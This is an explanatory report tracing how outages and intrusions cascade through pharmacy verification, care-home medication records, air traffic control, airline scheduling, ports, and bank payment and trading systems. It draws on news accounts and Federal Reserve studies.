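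The exemption does not cover older duties. ArentFox Schiff cites an April 2026 FDA warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which could not show that it bought only from authorized sellers and had handled products without the required identifier. The FDA is using the extra year to assess whether small pharmacies can afford and run the software. Until these pharmacies run it, they depend less on the data exchange than the large chains do, but they also have a weaker electronic record of where a pack has been.

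### The European check fails

On Saturday 21 March 2026, the European system stopped responding to many of the pharmacies that use it. Polskie Radio's *Pharmacy system outage disrupts prescription services across Poland and Europe* (2026) lists the affected countries as Poland, Austria, France, Norway, Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Romania, the Netherlands and Slovakia. The list comes from Poland's pharmacists' chamber, and it is less clear how badly each country was affected. Service returned, then failed again before 15:00 for several dozen minutes. Marcin Repelewicz, who heads the chamber's Lower Silesian branch, put the total disruption at about five hours and said it caused problems for roughly 11,000 Polish pharmacies. Some patients left without their medicine.

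The chamber promised to investigate, but press reports from that weekend give no confirmed cause. Dziennik.pl's *Potężna awaria w aptekach. System padł w kilkunastu krajach jednocześnie* inferred from the number of countries that central European servers were to blame. That is reasonable, but a simple shutdown of the central hub would not explain the outage, because national databases can answer most queries alone. When Finland's medicines verification body planned for the hub to be offline for up to ten hours that July, Lääkevarmennus' *Deployment of a new release and downtime in the EU Hub* (2026) warned only about packs from batches whose data had not yet reached the Finnish database. A common-cause failure would fit better, either a hub fault that disrupted the national systems or a defect in software that several countries use.

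The law did not require pharmacies to turn patients away. Under Article 29 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2016/161, a pharmacy with a technical problem at the moment of sale can supply the medicine if it records the pack's identifier and completes the check once the system works. German pharmacists follow this routine during maintenance. PTA in Love's *Wegen Wartung* tells them to note the serial number and product code, and PTA in Love's *Ab heute* says some pharmacy software stores the queries and sends them later. Staff without such software can write the codes down or photograph the packs.

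Pharmacies need the software because staff would otherwise have to copy many serial numbers by hand. ABDA counts 50 million scans a week in Germany and 16,601 public pharmacies, or roughly 3,000 weekly scans per pharmacy. In a pharmacy that opens 50 hours a week, a five-hour failure would affect about 300 scans. Fewer packs would be affected, since staff may scan the same pack on delivery and again at the till, but copying even 100 long serial numbers by hand would hold up a Saturday queue.

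A complete failure may be easier to handle than a slow one. 24Kurier's *Awaria systemu powoduje problemy z obsługą pacjentów w aptekach* reported the Polish chamber's statement that the system was barely working or answering with enormous delays. A program that switches to offline storage when it gets no reply may keep waiting for a late one, which holds up the customer. Pharmacies also rarely test the switch to offline storage. PTA in Love's *securPharm funktioniert nicht* quoted an owner who kept dispensing during an earlier German breakdown but was unsure whether his software was storing the queries. An assessor should ask pharmacies to demonstrate the switch with the network cable unplugged.

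Pharmacies must treat a pack that fails the check differently from one for which the check gives no answer. Staff must put a failed pack in a separate, labelled storage area while the system's operators investigate, according to DeutschesApothekenPortal's *securPharm FAQ*. If faulty software marked a million genuine packs as already used, pharmacies that followed the rules would quarantine good medicine. The exception for technical problems might not help them, because the database would appear to be working normally.

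### Missing records and wrong ones

A failure of this kind affected patient records in New Zealand on MediMap, a private platform that doctors use to prescribe, pharmacies to dispense and nurses to record each dose, mainly in care homes, hospices and disability services. The Aged Care Association said up to 60% of aged care facilities could be using it, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Patient details changed to 'deceased' in major NZ health app hack*. At about 13:30 on Sunday 22 February 2026, someone began changing MediMap's records.

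Libatique's *Medication system breach hits aged care across New Zealand* gives a nurse's account from a home with 60 residents. One resident had vanished from her screen, and when she searched by health number, she found the person listed as dead. More residents disappeared as the evening medicine round approached, and others had new ages or the name of Charlie Kirk, an American activist killed by a gunman the previous year. She estimated that up to 20 residents' records had changed. These residents' medicines included treatments for diabetes and heart disease.

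MediMap took the platform offline. Its director blamed login details stolen from a legitimate user, and the nurse said her home's logins had no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. In Libatique's *Self-described MediMap hacker reports erasing seized health data*, a security specialist suggests the intruder wanted to make a statement rather than steal data.

According to the Otago Daily Times, the changed fields included residents' names, birth dates, locations, prescribers, pharmacies, allergies, and whether they had died or left. MediMap said it had no evidence that anyone had altered the medication charts. Tracey Martin, who runs the Aged Care Association, was untroubled by the false deaths because staff could see that the residents were alive. She was right about the deaths, but a nurse cannot see a penicillin allergy and has no reason to question a missing warning if the record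 otherwise looks normal.

Wrong data can therefore be worse than none. Staff start the fallback when a screen is blank, but they carry on if a wrong record looks plausible, and the error reaches the patient. The residents were lucky that the intruder chose a famous name, because it was so obviously false.

A small number of subtle changes can also make a whole database unreliable. Suppose someone alters 1% of records at random and nobody knows which. A home with 60 residents then has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of having at least one wrong record, and staff have to check every resident's record. Taking the system offline, as MediMap did, leaves homes with missing records instead of wrong ones, which is usually safer if the homes can manage on paper.

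Working on paper took more staff. A nurse in Christchurch said her care home needed twice as many registered nurses on each shift to give out medication. Martin understood that all residents were still receiving their medicines, although some homes might have had to bring in qualified staff to double-check doses. Pharmacies had to reconstruct records too. James Westbury, whose two Wellington pharmacies support about 5,000 people in care, told RNZ (*MediMap hack*, 2026) that his staff went back through dispensing histories and often needed a prescriber to sign again. Regular medicines were manageable, but short courses, such as the antibiotic in the earlier example, were harder to reconstruct. Paper also introduces its own errors, and the president of New Zealand's college of GPs considered the hurried change of system the main clinical risk.

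Pharmacists had expected a digital backup, MediMap Go, to work if the main platform failed, but Westbury said it was offline too. Pulse+IT (2026) reported that MediMap told users its mobile versions were safe in aeroplane mode only if they had not synced since 13:30 on the Sunday. A backup that updates every few minutes protects against server failure, but it also copies any changes an intruder makes.

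MediMap began restoring service on 2 March, eight days after the breach. According to McBeth (2026), in *MediMap begins phased restoration after security incident*, homes whose resident information was unaltered came back first, once the company had validated it. The others had to confirm their residents' details first. All homes had to reconcile the medication changes that staff had made on paper during the outage, and electronic prescribing was to return only after the core system was stable. Most of that checking would have been unnecessary after a simple server failure. A care home can shorten this checking by printing its medication charts and allergy lists every day and keeping each copy for a week, so that staff have a version from before the first unauthorised change even if nobody notices it for several days.

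## Tracing how transport scheduling depends on the network

After an outage, an airline has to correct its records, as the care homes that used MediMap did. But its planes and crews keep moving while staff make the corrections, so an outage of a few hours can disrupt flights for days.

### What a schedule coordinates

A flight can leave only when a plane, its crew, a gate, a runway slot and the passengers are all ready at the same time. Trains, ships and lorries face similar constraints. Scheduling software works out the combinations weeks ahead and revises them when something goes wrong. The last column below gives planning estimates, not measurements.

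| What the schedule assigns | What limits it | What staff can do without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Each must be where its next trip starts, with its maintenance up to date | Track a few dozen on a whiteboard |
| Crews | Legal working hours, rest, and training for the type of vehicle | Phone each person; too slow for thousands |
| Slots | A runway, platform or quay has room only at certain times | Leave wide, fixed gaps between departures |
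| Passengers | Free seats on the right route | Write boarding passes by hand and rebook people at a desk |
| Cargo | The right container, cleared by customs, and a lorry to collect it | Work from a printed list, if someone printed one recently |

Crews are often the tightest limit. US rules cap an airline pilot's working period at 9 to 14 hours for a normal two-pilot crew, depending on the start time and number of flights, and require ten hours' rest before the next one.

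Suppose a crew with a 12-hour limit reports for work at 13:00 on a Friday. It is due to fly from Dallas to Denver, Phoenix and finally Seattle, finishing at 22:00 Dallas time. A stoppage that afternoon holds the crew in Denver for four hours and twenty minutes. The last flight would now end at 02:20, past the crew's limit of 01:00, so the airline cancels it and the plane spends the night in Phoenix. Early on Saturday, a rested crew and a full load of passengers are waiting in Seattle for that plane, which is 1,800 kilometres away. Unless the airline has a spare plane nearby, it has to cancel their flight too.

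### The stoppage of 13 November 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the country's air traffic control. A contractor, L3Harris, runs the telecommunications network that connects the FAA's radars, radio transmitters and control centres. L3Harris has been replacing the network's old copper lines with fibre and installing new routers that pass data between older and newer equipment. One of the sites for this work was a radio transmitter in El Dorado, Arkansas.

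An L3Harris technician tried to install the new router there on 21 October and failed. He returned on Friday 13 November and again had trouble. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained why in testimony to Congress, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A fault in the main fibre line, which the technician did not know about, stopped the router from configuring itself properly. The technician "ultimately forced it through", and this set off a flood of messages on the backup copper line that spread across the network.

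The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to the FAA statement quoted in AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. A modern web server could handle that rate of 200 to 250 attempts a second, but the FAA's older routers became unstable. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later described a "loop of data". In a loop, a router sends copies of a message to its neighbours, some copies come back, and the router sends them out again. If the number of copies doubled on each pass, one message would become about a thousand after ten passes.

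Controllers noticed trouble around 15:30 Eastern time. Radar and radio feeds cut in and out at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct planes at high altitude, and at several facilities that guide planes near airports. Qazinform's *Telecom failure grounds U.S. flights nationwide for over four hours* (2026) reports that the FAA stopped departures nationwide at 15:54, which by Duffy's account was 18 minutes after the first fault. Many feeds were still working, but controllers could not rely on them to keep planes apart, and each new departure would have added to their work.

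Finding the source took hours. An FAA employee helped trace it to El Dorado, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network then stabilized, and departures resumed at 20:15. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

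The centres failed together because they shared a network, so theirs was a common-cause failure, while the airline cancellations were a cascade. The stoppage was a case of malfunctioning automation. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and officials said the stoppage was unrelated to a Microsoft outage that had begun the day before.

A senator asked Duffy why anyone was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon. He replied that his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The FAA usually schedules maintenance at night for major facilities and during the day for remote sites. That makes sense if the worst outcome is that the site stops transmitting. But El Dorado caused damage by sending too much traffic, so an assessor should also ask how far a site's equipment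 can send traffic.

### How the planes in the air landed

About 3,500 planes were airborne when the FAA stopped departures. They could land safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, as AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports. Controllers could still talk to pilots and track their planes.

Pilots and controllers had further fallbacks in case the radios failed completely. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists backup and emergency frequencies, text messages and the satellite links on many airliners. A control tower can also signal with coloured lights, which a pilot acknowledges by rocking the wings. These methods suit a plane that needs permission to land, but they could not support a normal day's traffic.

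The remaining equipment was enough once departures stopped, because every landing left controllers with one plane fewer and hardly any new ones took off. The FAA still allowed critical medical, military and law enforcement flights, and it decided case by case whether to accept flights from abroad. Planes already in the air could wait only as long as their fuel lasted. American rules require a domestic airliner to carry enough to reach its destination, fly on to an alternate airport if the weather calls for one, and stay up for another 45 minutes. Most planes would have run out before the stoppage ended, so controllers had to keep landing them while the network was unstable.

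### Who blames what

The FAA, L3Harris and the router makers broadly agree that traffic from new Juniper routers overwhelmed older Cisco ones, but they disagree about why. Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line, but he also said the incident had exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. Duffy, his superior, told senators a day later that L3Harris had configured the router badly and put it in the wrong place. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he thought the router itself was sound.

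In a statement on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The company said it had asked "the router manufacturer" to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, said its device had worked as the installer configured it and that nobody had asked for a software change, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The Wall Street Journal reported that L3Harris had asked Cisco, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

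In its own analysis, which the Journal also saw, Cisco concluded that L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on Juniper routers at the edge of the network, although routers with that feature belong at its centre. It also said that L3Harris prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the instability. Cisco made the routers that failed, so it had a reason to look for the cause elsewhere. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that everyone involved had an interest in avoiding liability.

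The fibre fault could explain why the trouble began in El Dorado, and the router's configuration and placement could explain how it reached 17 centres. But the accounts don't explain why a new router in Amarillo also misbehaved, because Bedford's story of a forced installation on a broken line concerns only Arkansas.

AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the problem arose after 68 installations without incident. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a run of 68 successes would happen about one time in twenty even if each installation had an independent 4.3% chance of causing trouble. L3Harris plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a 1% risk per router would mean about 36 incidents. The FAA has halted further installations while it investigates.

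In early December, the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis of the cause. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight of the company. He complained that L3Harris had refused to hand over its records of network activity. L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the officials could read the records but not copy them. Bedford said the FAA had also been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

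Duffy's explanation changed over those weeks. On the night of the stoppage he blamed decades-old equipment and asked Congress for money to replace it. By December he was blaming "our vendor's error", although he accepted that the FAA should have supervised the vendor better. Old routers and a bad configuration could both have contributed, but new equipment would not prevent another bad configuration.

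The FAA had an earlier warning in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic and delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. The FAA found that a system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed. It then adopted procedures for testing network changes, but Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

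The FAA has also had more than one kind of problem with backup lines. The one in El Dorado worked, but it carried the flood. In September 2025, two cut fibre cables disabled both the main and backup data paths serving Dallas's airports, according to an American Airlines executive quoted in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

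### From four hours to three days

FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, counted 9,132 cancellations on the Friday, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA counted 12,462 but cautioned that the stoppage had not caused all of them. On Saturday, airlines cancelled more than 6,600 of 41,000 scheduled flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). FlightAware recorded another 2,291 by Sunday afternoon, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. flights approach normal after a weekend of ground stop disruptions*. FlightAware's figures for the three days add up to just over 18,000, matching the total Reuters published.

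By Monday morning, American Airlines had its planes and crews back in position and expected a largely normal day. But passengers who had not yet reached their destinations still needed empty seats on flights that other people had already booked. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) cites Reuters' estimate that the disruption affected more than 1.5 million people.

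Days to clear the backlog = stranded passengers ÷ free seats per day

Suppose American airlines carry 2.5 million passengers a day and fill 85% of their seats. They then offer 2.5 ÷ 0.85 = 2.94 million seats a day, and about 0.44 million of them are empty. If all 1.5 million people needed a new seat, clearing the backlog would take 1.5 ÷ 0.44 = 3.4 days. This estimate depends heavily on how full the planes are.

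| Share of seats filled | Free seats per day | Days to clear 1.5 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.63 million | 2.4 |
| 85% | 0.44 million | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.28 million | 5.4 |

A holiday would make the backlog worse. Asianet Newsable's *Thanksgiving Gridlock* reports that an airline lobby group forecast 2.8 million passengers a day for Thanksgiving 2025. With the same number of seats as in the example, only 0.14 million would be free each day, and the backlog would last more than ten days. Airlines add flights for holidays, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

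The estimate of 3.4 days is probably too high in one respect, because "affected" includes people who didn't need a new seat. Some were on flights that left late, and others gave up on travelling. The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) describes a mother and daughter who abandoned a trip from Dallas to Ohio after waiting more than four hours. If only 0.5 million people needed another flight, the backlog would take little more than a day to clear.

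Other omissions make the estimate too low. An empty seat from Boston to Miami doesn't help someone stuck in Denver, a family of four needs four seats together or nearly so, and a passenger with a connection needs a seat on two flights. The calculation also assumes that airlines run their full timetable from the first day. On the Saturday they cancelled 16% of flights. If the cancelled flights were of average size, the remaining planes had about 2.47 million seats for the 2.5 million people already booked that day, so the backlog would have grown slightly. An assessor should therefore start the count on the day flights have spare seats again, not when the network recovers.

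### When crew records no longer match reality

The November stoppage disabled the FAA's network but left the airlines' own scheduling software running. Recovery can take much longer when an airline does not know where its crews are.

Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews in December 2022, after a winter storm hit most American airlines just before Christmas. The others largely recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights over the last ten days of the month, disrupting the journeys of more than two million people. Its crew-scheduling software could rearrange future flights but could not keep up with the number of changes that had already happened. By the time staff found a crew for a flight, another cancellation had often made that assignment useless. Pilots and flight attendants waited for hours on the phone to tell the company which city they were in.

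Southwest recovered by cutting its timetable to about a third of its normal size for several days while it moved planes and crews to where they needed to be. It resumed a nearly full timetable on 30 December, days after the weather had improved. A smaller timetable means more cancellations at first, but it gives schedulers fewer new changes to deal with while they correct the old ones.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at many organizations, including Delta Air Lines and American Airlines. American was close to normal by the next day, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta said its crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Restarting the computers did not restore the schedule, because staff still had to find the crews and work out who could legally fly. Delta put the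 cost at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike argued that Delta's own response had prolonged the disruption. American's faster recovery lends some support to this, although the two airlines used different systems.

An airline can reduce this risk by regularly saving a list of every crew member's location, hours worked and next assignment on a separate system. The list goes out of date quickly, but it gives schedulers a starting point for reassigning crews. Crews can then report changes through a simple web form or text message instead of waiting for someone to answer the phone. The airline should also test how many changes its software can process in an hour under the load of a day with thousands of cancellations.

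### Check-in desks and container terminals

A schedule can also be correct but impossible to carry out. On the night of 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled check-in and boarding software from the American company Collins Aerospace. The software lets several airlines share desks and gates, and airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin relied on it. Planes and crews were ready, but staff had to check passengers in by hand. Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half of the following Monday's departures because the manual process could not handle a full timetable.

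Passengers who had checked in online and carried only hand luggage were easier to process because they did not need a check-in desk. An airport can therefore shorten its queues by telling people to check in at home and leave large bags behind. Staff still need to confirm who has boarded, so they should have printed passenger lists or a device that works without the shared software.

Freight also depends on the network at the port gate, where lorries collect containers. On 10 November 2023, the port operator DP World found intruders in its Australian network and disconnected it from the internet. Its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle handle about 40% of the country's container trade. Cranes could still unload ships, but lorries could not collect the containers because the systems that manage collections were down. The terminals reopened three days later with about 30,000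 containers waiting, and needed roughly another week to clear them. An industrial dispute was already slowing work there, so the outage does not explain the whole delay.

A passenger backlog shrinks when some passengers take a refund and stay at home, but almost every delayed container still has to leave the port. If a terminal that normally releases 1,000 containers a day closes for three days, it has 3,000 extra to move. With enough lorries and staff to release 1,200 a day, it needs 15 days to catch up, because new arrivals take up 1,000 of those daily releases. The terminal can release medicines and chilled food first if it has a current list of what each container holds and where it is in the stack.

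## Tracing how payments, banks and markets depend on the network

A cashier needs to know within seconds whether a customer's card payment has been approved, whereas a container can wait at a port for two weeks. Moving the money afterwards is less urgent and can take days even when everything works.

### From the till to the settlement account

When a customer buys $40 of groceries by card, the shop's terminal sends the card details and the amount to the shop's bank, or to a payment company acting for it. The bank or payment company passes them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards them to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the card, looks for signs of fraud, confirms that the customer has $40 to spend and sets that amount aside. Its approval normally reaches the till within a few seconds. No money moves between the banks during this step, which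 they call authorization.

Clearing starts when the shop sends in its completed sales, often overnight. The network then works out what each bank owes the others. If Bank A's customers spent $10 million at shops that use Bank B, and Bank B's customers spent $8 million at shops that use Bank A, Bank A owes Bank B the $2 million difference. Settlement is the payment of that $2 million, usually a business day or so later, through accounts at a commercial bank or the central bank.

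| Step | How soon it has to happen | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | While the customer waits | Stops the sale, unless the customer has cash or the terminal can approve the card offline |
| Clearing | Within a few days | Delays the shop's money; the terminal can store sales and send them later |
| Settlement | By the end of the agreed day | Leaves some banks short of money they were counting on |

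If the bank that issued a card is down but the rest of the system is working, the card network can approve small purchases on the bank's behalf, within limits the bank set beforehand. That doesn't help when the connection to the network fails, as it did for debit cards across Canada during the 2022 Rogers outage.

When payments settle late, a small shop that pays its suppliers out of yesterday's sales may not be able to pay them today, even though its customers already have their groceries. Banks have the same problem with much larger sums.

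### How one bank can drain the others

Banks in the United States make large payments through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. It moves reserves, the money banks keep in accounts at the central bank. Fedwire settles each payment separately and immediately, so no bank has to trust another to pay at the end of the day. But the sender needs enough money in its account for every payment, so banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones.

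Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with $20 million in reserves. A owes B $100 million, B owes C $100 million, and C owes A $100 million. On a normal day, each bank sends and receives $20 million five times, so all three debts are paid by evening.

Now A's computers fail. A cannot send payments but can still receive them, because Fedwire credits A's account as soon as C's instruction arrives. B gets nothing from A and can send C only the $20 million it started with. C adds that to its own $20 million and sends A $40 million.

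| Bank | Opening reserves | Normally sends | Sends when A fails | Closing reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $100 million | $0 | $60 million |
| B | $20 million | $100 million | $20 million | $0 |
| C | $20 million | $100 million | $40 million | $0 |

Bank A's failure directly stops $100 million of payments, but a total of $240 million goes unpaid. All the money is in Bank A's account, and Bank A cannot use it.

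The central bank can fix this by lending to B alone. With an extra $80 million, B pays C in full and C pays A in full. The next day A recovers and sends B the overdue $100 million, B repays the loan, and all three banks are back at $20 million. With a larger buffer of $100 million, B could have paid C without borrowing, but it would have started the next day with an empty account if A had still been down.

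### A simulated attack on a large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, repeated this exercise with real payments, using Fedwire records from 2018. Banks and other users sent about $2.8 trillion over Fedwire on an average day that year, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. For each day, they deleted every payment that one of those five had sent, left all other payments as they were, and recalculated the reserves each remaining bank would have had that evening.

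They counted a bank as "impaired" if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. A bank whose reserves average $50 billion, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, is impaired below $46 billion, though it could probably still pay everyone. The measure detects an unusual drain on reserves, which can happen long before a bank runs out of money.

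In the working paper, an attack on one of the five impaired 6% of banks on average. Those banks held an average of 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's, because the largest banks mostly pay each other. In the version Eisenbach and colleagues published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, that share was 31%, which replaces the earlier figure. The working paper's other results may also have changed.

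The simulation assumes the worst for the attacked bank, which sends no payments all day and has no fallback, but optimistically assumes that other banks keep paying as usual. In a second version, the other banks notice that money is missing and hold back their own payments. This barely raised the number of impaired banks, but the payments they withheld could exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy. For comparison, Fedwire's ordinary daily traffic is dozens of times daily output.

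The length of the outage matters more. If the attacked bank stayed down, the combined shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, about half of all US bank reserves in 2018. An attack also did about 25% more damage on a day when the target had unusually large payments to make than on an average day, and 63% more on the worst possible day. A faulty program would hit such a day only by chance, but an intruder who had been reading the bank's records could wait for one.

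Eisenbach and colleagues also examined whether small banks could endanger large ones. On 9% of days, they found a group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose joint failure would impair at least one of the largest banks. Small banks are unlikely to fail together by chance, but many buy their payment software from the same few companies.

### A real attack on a payments provider

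One of those companies found intruders and disconnected its own servers for several days, according to *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023). More than 50 banks lost their usual connection to Fedwire. The paper, by two Federal Reserve Board economists with access to confidential records of the event, doesn't name the company or give the date. The banks' loss of connection was a common-cause failure, and any resulting shortage at banks waiting for their money would be a cascade.

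The affected banks could still enter payments by hand on a Fedwire website or read them out over the phone, usually no more than three per call. But the Federal Reserve accepts such payments only from people it has approved in advance, who must also prove their identity. The share of these banks that sent at least one payment fell from 93% on a normal day to 74% on the first day of the attack.

The affected banks sent the largest payments first where they could, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that the attack cut the value of these banks' payments by 46% on the first day. The banks normally sent 0.7% of all payments on Fedwire, so the attack disrupted 0.46 × 0.7% = 0.32% of the total. Without fallbacks, it would have disrupted the full 0.7%. In their 2025 published version, Kotidis and Schreft therefore credit continuity plans with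 reducing the effect by more than half.

The banks sent 72% less by value than on the same day a week earlier, so on this simpler measure the fallbacks saved only a little more than a quarter of the usual value. The 46% figure comes from a statistical model that compares affected and unaffected banks' payments to the same recipient on the same day, which removes the influence of other events. On either measure, the attack stopped well under 1% of Fedwire payments.

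The next question is what happened to the banks that were waiting for the money. They covered the gap in different ways depending on their size:

- The largest banks drew on their reserves.
- Other large banks borrowed from lenders in the overnight market.
- Small banks, particularly those with low reserves, were more likely than usual to borrow from the Federal Reserve.

The last effect was small. For a small bank with low reserves and no recent market loans, each extra percentage point of reliance on the affected banks raised the chance of a Federal Reserve loan on the first day by about 0.04 percentage points. At the average reliance of 15%, the increase was about 0.6 points. Probably few of these banks needed the loan, but it may have been the only quick source of money for those that did.

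Together, these measures nearly stopped the spread. The waiting banks sent significantly less than usual during normal hours on the first day, but they caught up enough that evening to leave a drop just short of statistical significance. Later days had no significant drop. The study shows that banks borrowed and kept paying, but not how many payments would have failed if the Federal Reserve had refused to lend.

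It is also a weak guide to the failure of a giant bank. Each of the five most active banks sends roughly 10% of Fedwire payments, about 14 times as much as all the affected banks combined. Staff working by phone could not replace those payments, and the banks waiting for the money would need far larger loans.

### Delayed money and wrong balances

On Monday 16 November 2026, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, found that their cash machine cards did not work and that branches could not complete transactions, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. The bank blamed a bug in systems on its own premises. An FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. By the evening, the bank was processing transactions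 normally again.

People also reported problems at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the payment service Zelle on Downdetector, a website that counts complaints. Zelle was running, and Bank of America said its systems were too, according to NDTV's *JP Morgan Resolves "Technical Issue" That Delayed Customers' Transactions*. Their customers had to wait when the other side of a payment was at Chase, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. The disruption looked like a failure of the whole banking system because customers whose transfers are stuck usually complain about the bank or app they are using. A rise in complaints about a company therefore does not show that the fault is there.

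The outage was one of about six in the United States within a week, and some experts doubted that this was chance. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* quotes the head of a technology company who suspected a shared supplier or update. Senator Mark Warner suggested instead that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organizations are rushing out many fixes at once. JPMorgan's faulty release would fit his theory, but nobody has published evidence that it was a rushed security fix. Officials and the companies said the outages were unrelated.

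JPMorgan insisted throughout that customers "still have access to their accounts and funds". That did little to help people who couldn't withdraw money from cash machines, but it matters for recovery because, as with MediMap's patient records, restoring access and clearing the queue is enough only if the records are correct.

Customers cannot always tell a slow system from a wrong balance. Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026) says that some customers reported missing balances that Monday, and an app that fails to fetch a balance can make an account look empty. In June 2020, some Chase accounts did show the wrong amount, because their balances had not updated overnight. BNN Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Technical Issue Affected Some Accounts, Now Fixed* (2020) reports that some customers saw thousands of dollars missing, and others saw thousands extra. The bank corrected the balances by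 9:00 on Sunday morning.

Money can also reach a bank without reaching the customer. In November 2023 The Clearing House, a company that passes wage payments between US banks, sent some payment instructions with the names and account numbers masked, so the banks could not tell whose money it was. CBS News' *Customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks grappling* describes people still waiting for their pay the following Monday, three days after the Federal Reserve declared the problem resolved.

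The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had a much worse failure in June 2012. Its staff upgraded the software that processed overnight updates to customers' accounts, encountered problems and removed the upgrade without first testing the effects. The older version was incompatible, and the updates stopped. The failure affected more than 6.5 million customers of RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank, some of them for weeks. Some could not see a correct balance, pay a mortgage or get cash abroad, and some companies could not pay their staff. Regulators later fined the group £56 million.

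RBS took so long to recover because each night's update starts from the previous night's result. Suppose a customer has £200, receives £1,500 in wages and owes £900 in rent. If the wages are missing when the rent falls due, the bank refuses the rent payment. Adding the wages a few days later corrects the balance, but the landlord is still unpaid, so staff have to find the refused payment, send it again, refund any charge and recalculate the interest. RBS had applied the wrong interest to some accounts and issued inaccurate statements, so its staff had to correct past transactions while new ones kept arriving.

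Dated copies of its records help a bank, as they help a care home, but the bank also needs a list of every transaction since the last good nightly copy to rebuild its accounts.

### Trading programs that react to prices

Payment failures spread because one institution is waiting for another's money. Trading programs can affect each other without such a link because they all react to the same prices. If one program sells heavily, the price falls, and other programs may respond by selling too.

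Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, showed in 2012 how fast a single program can do damage. On 1 August it began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The new software used a signal that had once activated a now-abandoned function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived, the server kept sending out more orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. Staff guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the other seven servers, which then began sending out excess orders too. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million and needed a rescue by investors within days.

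In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, by contrast, the programs worked roughly as designed. According to US regulators, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the American stock market and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If reselling raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, for example, such a program would sell 2,700 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

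In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, and most of the drop and recovery took place within half an hour. The fall in stock index futures stopped after the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. The cause of the crash is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed is also disputed.

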